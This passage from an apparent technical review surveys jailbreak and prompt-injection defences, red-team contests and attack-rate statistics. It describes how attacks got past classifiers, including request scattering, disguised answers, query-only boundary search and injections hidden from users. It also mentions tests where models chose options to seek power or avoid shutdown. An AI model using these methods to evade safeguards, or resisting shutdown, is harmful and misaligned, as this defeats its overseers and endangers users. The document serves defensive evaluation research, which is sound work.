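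Another limitation is that the study mostly tested defences one at a time, while a company would probably combine several. The few combinations it tested were not encouraging. Adding the PIGuard filter to MetaSecAlign lowered the search's success rate from 96% to 64%, but the rate was 61% when PIGuard protected the ordinary Llama model from which MetaSecAlign was built. Training the model against injections therefore added no visible protection beyond what the filter provided.

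### Stacked filters

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. An adaptive attacker gets more attacks through by searching for text that both filters miss.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with one filter before the open model Qwen3-14B and another after it. An existing attack that rephrases requests never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful questions, but an attack designed for the whole system succeeded on 71% of them. That attacker could tell which component had blocked each request. An attack developed on a similar system, with no access to the target, still succeeded on 33%. The filters were strict enough to reject 15% of the harmless requests in the test, a rate few companies would accept.

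Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a more sophisticated stack. The original version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), has two filters trained on synthetic examples that follow written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One checks the model's answer as it appears, and the other checks the prompt for attempts to get round the answer filter.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted the second problem for filters that see only the output. The Anthropic team responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, and later added an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the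 protected model's internal signals. The probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger text classifier. A text classifier's errors overlapped less with the probe's than with another text classifier's, so combining it with the probe gave better protection.

The team paid people to attack successive versions of the defence. It counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

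| Version | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version added 3.5% as much computation as the original did. Its lower rate of weaknesses is encouraging but is based on a single discovery. At the original rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The questions and prizes also changed between some of the tests. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found ways to defeat the third version across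 many questions.

In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published the first fully automated attack known to defeat constitutional classifiers in a released product (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*). The attack relied only on information about whether each query was blocked. After months of development, it took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. The researchers' accounts were exempt from bans, but an ordinary account would probably have been closed after repeated blocks. The researchers recommend that companies monitor patterns across queries, because the attack triggers many blocks before it succeeds.

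*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later tested the same attack on three Claude models with a set of 25 harmful biology requests. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges evaded the latest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. Developers can therefore no longer count on attacks to make a model's answers worse, as some earlier ones did. Two of those earlier attacks had cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

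Good layered filters can make an attack take much more effort and leave a record of many blocked attempts. This protects users only if the company notices those attempts and closes the account in time.

### Newer defences under adaptive testing

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, combined protective instructions in the prompt with a check on the answer. The model rereads its answer in a fresh context, without the attacker's text, and withholds it if it seems harmful. On 300 harmful requests, fixed attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the protected Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0% against the protected Llama 3.1 8B. When another language model could rewrite each failed attack, with up to ten attempts in all, the rates rose to 45.0% and 11.7%. Without the defence, the rates under these adaptive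 attacks would have been 74.3% and 47.7%.

Most of the increase came from having more attempts, not from reading the replies. In a sample of 100 requests to the protected Qwen model, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could see the replies and 41 when it could not. Making refusals vaguer would therefore give little protection.

The answer check reduced successful attacks more than extra instructions did. On Qwen, combining two kinds of protective instruction lowered the success rate of fixed attacks only from 20.3% to 18.3%, and adding the answer check lowered it to 9.7%. Instructions tend to fail together because they all depend on the model obeying them. Of the requests that got past Spotlighting under adaptive attack, 73% also got past a simple safety reminder. But the full defence also increased refusals of harmless questions worded to resemble harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen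 and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

Testing with fixed attacks can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. On Llama, fixed attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against Spotlighting and 8.0% against the safety reminder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adaptive attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time against Spotlighting and 16.3% against the safety reminder.

Activation consistency training changes the model's weights instead. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, pair each clean prompt with a version that contains an attack. They fine-tune the model to minimise

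sum over layers and final prompt tokens of |*h*(attacked prompt) − *h*₀(clean prompt)|²,

where *h* is the internal activity of the model being trained and *h*₀ is that of the original model. For prompt injection, the clean prompt omits the planted instruction, so the model learns to respond as if the instruction were absent. For jailbreaks, it is the plain harmful request, which the original model is more likely to refuse.

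The team tested five reasoning models and used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended version. These attackers succeeded almost every time on undefended models. Activation training reduced successful jailbreaks to nearly zero on three of the five models, but it worked less well against prompt injection. On GPT-OSS-20B, 37.0% of adaptive injections still succeeded after activation training, compared with 57.4% after training that matched the model's written output instead of its internal activity. The output method had done better against fixed attacks, with 4.4% succeeding on one benchmark, compared with 29.6% for activation training. Neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B from adaptive injection. The adaptive injections only tried to make the model print a set phrase, so the results may not carry over to agents with tools.

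### Training on many versions of the same attack

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack. The finding comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents trained on larger and smaller collections of attacks. This result does not show that trained agents were easier to hijack than untrained ones.

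He and his colleagues used two existing attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect successful injections against small models. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The team trained copies of the model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct behaviour. They then tested the copies against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. It also includes results for a third collection, produced by the team's own program, PIPETTE.

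| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen, and produced the most robust agent every time, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

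Variety is a more likely explanation. Rewarding a program for every success gives it little incentive to try new strategies once it has found one that works. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that their program could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) observes that most earlier injection programs were designed for success and efficiency, without variety of technique as an explicit goal.

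PIPETTE gives an extra reward for a successful attack whose strategy is missing from its collection. To compare the programs, He and colleagues had a language model score how well the strategies in each collection explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60. The researchers have not checked these scores against human judgement, and they acknowledge that poor coverage may not be the only cause of the difference in robustness.

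The complete PIPETTE defence also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task hijacked between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested. On GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger search's success rate fell from 92.5% before training to 10% afterwards, while performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

### What a convincing evaluation must contain

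The attackers in a test should know how the defence works. He and colleagues note that researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who know the defence and for attackers who revise their attempts after each failure. Their own searches revised failed attempts but had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence of how PIPETTE would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

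A test also needs a capable attacker. Two tests of Meta-SecAlign (the MetaSecAlign of the 12-defence study) used similar evolutionary searches. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the attacks, while He and colleagues reached 12.5% with an attacking model of only 4 billion weights. The defended models also differed, at 70 and 8 billion weights, and attacks on the smaller one succeeded only 17.5% of the time even without the defence. The 12.5% figure alone could therefore easily make the defence look more effective than it is. An evaluation should also report the same attack's success rate against the undefended model, and show how success grows with the number of attempts.

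Testing with one attack program is not enough, because a defence may resist one method and fail against another. Nasr and colleagues recommend including skilled people and telling them about every defence. They also checked successful attacks by hand, because their reinforcement learning attacker sometimes found text that scored well without achieving the attack's goal. If a company relies on bans or monitoring, the test should include them and record how many attempts an attacker makes before losing access.

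An evaluation of a defence must measure ordinary work as well as attacks. An email assistant that stops working whenever a message looks unusual will rarely leak emails, but its owner will soon turn the defence off. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's collection, Llama 3.1 8B completed 15% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 40%.

Developers can strengthen an evaluation further by releasing the defence in a form that outsiders can easily attack, so that the result does not depend on which attacks the developers can think of.

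## Public attack contests and published attack rates for released models

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run two large contests in which members of the public attacked leading models for prize money. Participants made about two million attempts in total. Developers also publish attack success rates for their own models, sometimes from tests that Gray Swan provides. The published rates range from zero to almost 80%, largely because they measure different things.

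### Two contests with different rules

The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran for a month in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes its 44 simulated deployments, in which models acted as agents with tools, stored data and written rules. In one, a shopping assistant with access to its user's age, 14, was not supposed to buy the user a gun. Contestants could send the agent one or more messages as its user, or plant instructions in something it would read, such as a log entry. AI judges scored the results immediately, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to government experts.

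Contestants got every model to show every kind of forbidden behaviour the contest covered. Planted instructions had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

The later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (the Injection Arena), tested only planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 scenarios in which agents use tools such as email, 15 in which they write code, and eight in which they operate a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The attacker controls one passage in an email, file or web page. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent mail, and the attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves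 it out of the summary.

| | Agent Challenge | Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Kinds of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Attack must stay hidden from the user | No | Yes, in most scenarios |
| Published rate | Successes per user session | Successes per attempt |

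Contestants in the Injection Arena could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant would know less, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their attack rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. The limit does not cover multi-turn attacks, which the contest excluded.

### Attacks that the user does not notice

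People who use an agent mostly read its final answer, so an attack can do more damage if the answer gives no sign of it. In 32 of the Injection Arena's 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. The attack succeeded only if every score was above 7. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model.

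The concealment rule makes the published rates lower than the rates at which agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest published rate, 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on its answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest published rate, 0.5%. Only 23.7% of its harmful actions passed the check on its answer, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions may matter more to the owner of an email assistant, because being told about a leak afterwards lets the owner react sooner but doesn't undo the leak.

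Opus 4.5's results also varied widely between scenarios, despite its low average. Contestants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate as attempts continued, so contestants did not appear to be running out of attacks that worked.

### Why the contests do not show a trend

The average success rate was 12.7% in the Agent Challenge and 3.2% in the Injection Arena. Most of this fourfold difference comes from how the rates were calculated, so it is not evidence that models became more robust. For the Agent Challenge, Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions, which can include several attempts. Dividing their 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, almost the same as in the Injection Arena.

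The Injection Arena's attack success rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Contestants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, including those never submitted. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead gives 12.8%, almost the same as the Agent Challenge's 12.7%. A reader could therefore find a large improvement, no change or a large decline, depending on which two figures they compare.

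The contests' attack rates would not be comparable even with the same denominator. The Agent Challenge included both direct attacks and indirect ones, which succeeded more often, and it did not require concealment. The Injection Arena turned off developers' filters where possible and ran most of its models without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering. The scenarios, prizes and contestants also differed, and a few skilled people found a disproportionate share of the successful attacks in the Injection Arena.

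Comparisons between models within the Injection Arena are more reliable, because most models faced a similar number of attackers (between 130 and 160) and contestants did not know which model they were attacking. The organisers gave each contestant a different set of false names for the models, so contestants could not use reputation to pick out a supposedly weak one.

### Attacks that work on several models

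After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of these rates are much higher than in the contest because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model.

Attacks that beat robust models transferred best. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues found the same asymmetry a year earlier. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that beat robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection probably also contributes, since only unusually strong attacks beat Opus 4.5. Either way, an attacker who does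 not know which model a company uses would do well to develop attacks against the most robust one available.

Some attacks also work across scenarios. One contestant wrote a template that needed only small changes to succeed in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The Agent Challenge produced a similar template, which worked on 58% of behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. Once someone shares such a template, an attacker needs little skill to use it.

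Contestants could copy an approach from one model to the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The replays also ran each attack only once per model, and an attack could fail even against the model it had originally beaten, so a single failed replay is weak evidence that a model resists an attack.

In the replays, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this improvement may be real, but the comparison favors Gemini 3 Pro because contestants had written attacks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for the newer model.

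### Capability, size and newer versions

The contests give only weak evidence that more capable models recognise attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates for 13 models with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but with 13 models a correlation would need to be about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

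The link between capability and robustness looks stronger within a model family. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5, and 1.3% against the still smaller Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. Some model pairs in the Agent Challenge also fit this view. For example, GPT-4.5 is more capable than GPT-4o and about ten times as large, but it was not correspondingly more robust.

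More reasoning before an answer improved robustness only a little. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust in the Agent Challenge and had almost no effect on OpenAI's o3-mini. In the Injection Arena's replays, 30% of attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested whether size predicts resistance to jailbreaks in seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, a fairly strong tendency for larger models to be more robust. With only seven models, the correlation would have needed to reach about −0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study found no significant relationship but was too small to rule one out.

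The study's measure of success is also uncertain. It counted 29.1% of all attacks as successful, but its judge model rated only 2.6% of answers fully harmful. The other successes were rated partly harmful. A cruder judge, which looked for standard refusal phrases, had made Llama 3.1 8B seem more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 8B, partly because it missed refusals with curly apostrophes. With the judge model, the attack success rates for the two Llama models were almost equal, at 18.4% and 17.2%.

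A newer version can also be less robust than the one it replaces. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used automated attacks to request 7,826 kinds of harmful content from three Claude models. One attack was a tree search, in which an attacking model wrote several prompts, kept the most promising and revised them based on the replies. Another was a persuasion attack, in which the attacking model rewrote the request once without seeing a reply. Others used fixed disguises, including codes and standard role-play frames. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different developer, rated the answer harmful.

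| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the highest combined rate, three times that of Fable 5. Most of the difference came from persuasion, where the success rate was 18 times as high. The models were also weak on different subjects. On requests about psychological manipulation, persuasion worked 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, while Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical subjects such as ransomware. A company that upgrades its model therefore cannot assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old one on every subject.

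Franco acknowledges a serious flaw in the comparison, which is that the attacks on Fable 5.1 came from a newer attacking model, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. The newer model may generate more persuasive requests, which could explain some of the increase. Franco also argues that the judges' biases should not affect the gaps between models, because the same five judges assessed every model. That does not necessarily follow, because judges can make more mistakes about one model's style of answer than another's. The judges also disagreed about what counts as harmful, with one accepting 66.5% of the suspected jailbreaks and another 20.0%.

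Fable 5's low rate under tree search reflects how seldom it replied rather than better judgement. It replied to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Refusing to reply protects against misuse, but a model that refuses more often may also turn away more legitimate users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, so even the newest rates in Franco's study describe an older version.

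### Rates that developers publish

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, citing the system card, that resistance to jailbreaks also fell in OpenAI's November 2026 models, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz calls this a partial remedy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect prompt injection attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The model scored 99.99% against direct attacks, in which users try to override the application's instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the same direct score for GPT-6 Sol, a model from the same generation, but an indirect failure rate of 2.87%, 14 times Astra's. A company using another model from the same generation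 therefore cannot rely on the flagship's score.

The table compares these rates with others from 2026. The Decoder reported the Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat and the blog SuperAlign took the Claude Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 1 | 0.21% |
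| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 1 | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
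| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding, with or without safeguards | 200 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same single-attempt rate, but they faced different attacks, so the table does not show that they are equally robust. OpenAI's injection test also uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trains its models against. A model could do well on the test by learning to recognise GPT-Red's methods without becoming equally resistant to other attackers. OpenAI reduces this problem in its fixed jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it did not use to generate training data.

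### How the setting changes the rate

Attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 differ greatly between settings. No attack succeeded within 200 attempts in constrained coding, where the agent worked with terminal tools, but 78.6% of attacks did on a graphical interface. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the latter rate to 57.1%, which would still be a poor result for anyone whose agent faces a persistent attacker.

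Coding was also the most robust setting in the Injection Arena, with an attack success rate of 2.51%, compared with 3.13% for graphical interfaces and 4.82% for other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because the coding scenarios, which they based on transcripts of real agents at work, resemble the models' safety training more closely than the simulated scenarios do. If so, agents may be less robust in unfamiliar applications than in the ones their developers trained them on.

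Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were more vulnerable to attack when using graphical interfaces than when using other tools, while every other model that could use both was more vulnerable with other tools. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time on graphical interfaces and 8.9% with other tools. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%.

A 0% attack success rate on one test may not hold for later versions or harder tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports, from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, that adaptive injection attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time on Fable 5 and 2.09% on Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The older Opus 4.6 scored 0%. It is unclear from the rates alone whether Opus 4.8 was weaker or the test was harder.

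Indirect attacks generally succeed more often than direct ones in developers' tests, as they did in the Agent Challenge. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for GPT-5.6. The model's overall score could therefore be much too optimistic for the owner of an email assistant. A more useful figure is the success rate of indirect attacks on agents that handle email, ideally tested with the same safeguards the assistant uses.

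### Repeated attempts and weak scenarios

Claude Opus 5's results on Gray Swan's benchmark nearly fit one fixed probability of success. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − 0.998^15 = 3.0%,

compared with the 2.0% that The Decoder reported. Rounding explains part of the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

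Differences between scenarios could explain the rest. Suppose that the model gives way 6% of the time in one scenario out of 30 and never in the other 29. The average rate for a single attempt is 0.06/30, or 0.2%. The average within 15 attempts is

(1 − 0.94^15)/30 = 2.0%.

Both figures then match the published ones. Real scenarios would differ more gradually, and attacks on the same scenario may resemble each other, so if one fails, the next is likely to fail too. Either effect makes the success rate within 15 attempts lower than independent attempts would give.

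The two accounts predict very different results for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a fixed 0.2% chance of success in every scenario, 100 attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success. If the weakness is confined to one scenario in 30, the average across scenarios rises only to 3.3% and stays there. Most owners then face less risk, but an owner whose assistant resembles the weak scenario faces much more, because an attacker who makes 100 attempts on it is almost certain to succeed. Developers could help owners tell which case applies by publishing the rate for each scenario as well as the average.

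### Whether prompt injection is nearly solved

The Decoder suggested in July 2026 that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Progress on Gray Swan's tests has certainly been fast. Zou and colleagues built a benchmark from 4,700 of the Agent Challenge's successful attacks and ran it on 19 models in 2025. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attacks. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute also ran tests on 19 scenarios from this benchmark. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of those tests, reports that single attempts succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even with 100 attempts.

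In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. But on coding and computer-use safety tests, Anthropic found that the model scored between two of its earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Benchmarks made from old attacks can overstate a new model's robustness, for the same reason that fixed attack lists overstate a defence's. In the Injection Arena, the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL had a 0% success rate on Claude Opus 4.5, but contestants who could work on Opus 4.5 directly broke it in 13 scenarios. Jailbreaks show a similar difference. Fable 5 resisted almost all of Franco's fixed disguises, but tree search succeeded on 5% of requests.

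Developers may also have trained on attacks similar to the benchmark's. After the Injection Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the successful attacks on its own models and on open models, to help it improve its defences. If a laboratory trained on these attacks, its later models' scores on similar ones may overstate how well they would resist new attacks.

The low rates are good evidence that attackers who reuse known methods will now usually fail against the best models. This helps the owner of an email assistant, because many attackers will try nothing else. The rates are much weaker evidence about skilled attackers who study a particular model, and the declines reported for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 suggest that gains in robustness can be lost. Even at a 0.2% rate, a company whose agents read 1,000 hostile messages a day would face an average of two successful attacks daily.

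A new contest would test more directly whether skilled attackers still succeed. Gray Swan plans to hold regular contests, with new scenarios and current models each time, and to test each model with and without reasoning. It also wants to repeat each attack several times, so that the measured success rates depend less on whether an attack happened to work once.

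## Forecasts of rare failures from small samples

A model can pass every test its developer runs and still fail many times a day, because people use it far more often than anyone can test it. Suppose it gives a harmful answer once in every 100,000 uses. A test of 1,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of producing one, while a billion uses would produce about 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

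Larger tests soon become too expensive. A developer would need about a million answers to see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers ten times. Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. Some extrapolate from prompts that nearly caused a failure, some replay real conversations with the new model, and others oversample failures and then correct the estimated failure rate.

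### Extrapolating from near-failures

A test that records one answer per prompt does not show how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose its most probable token, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the team sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

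*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Two prompts can both pass a test even if this probability is 5% for one and one in a billion for the other. The Anthropic team found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample of prompts grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger, so a developer can forecast them for samples too large to test.

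The method converts each elicitation probability into a score,

*s* = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. The score has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line on this scale never gives a probability above 1. Let *S*(*s*) be the share of prompts that score above *s*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the kind called Gumbel, for which

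*S*(*s*) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(*s* − *μ*)/*β*)),

where *μ* sets the distribution's location and *β* its spread. For high scores the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−*ε*) is almost equal to *ε* when *ε* is tiny. The share is therefore close to exp(−(*s* − *μ*)/*β*), and its logarithm is a straight line,

log *S*(*s*) ≈ *a* *s* + *b*,

with *a* = −1/*β* and *b* = *μ*/*β*. Now let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. By definition *S*(*Q*(*n*)) is 1/*n*, so −log *n* = *a* *Q*(*n*) + *b*, and

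*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The paper mistakenly prints this formula with the sign of *b* reversed. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), who tested the method independently, give the version above in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 scores above −1.5 and one in 1,000 above −1.2. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 1.1% and 3.6%. The fitted line has *a* = −7.68 and *b* = −16.12, so every tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.3 to the score. For one prompt in 100,000, the forecast score is −0.6, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 16%. (With the misprinted sign, the answer would be 97%.)

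In practice, the team fits the line to the ten highest scores, so small chance differences in those scores can change the forecast considerably. If the one-in-1,000 score had been −1.1 instead of −1.2, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would be 26%.

A developer may also want to know the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets a single answer. This is

1 − product over all prompts of (1 − *p*),

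and it can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 0.005%, it is over 99%.

### How well the straight line holds

Jones and colleagues did not prove that language models must follow a Gumbel distribution. They argued by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls predictably as developers use more computation, and then tested whether the forecasts worked.

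In the main test, a language model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, intended to draw out information about making or handling them. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when the team used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

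The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These errors are less important than they seem, because the team mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is usually tiny. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the key information anywhere in each answer. The typical error in that test was a factor of 1.5.

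The method also worked without hostile prompts. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the model's highest chance of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average.

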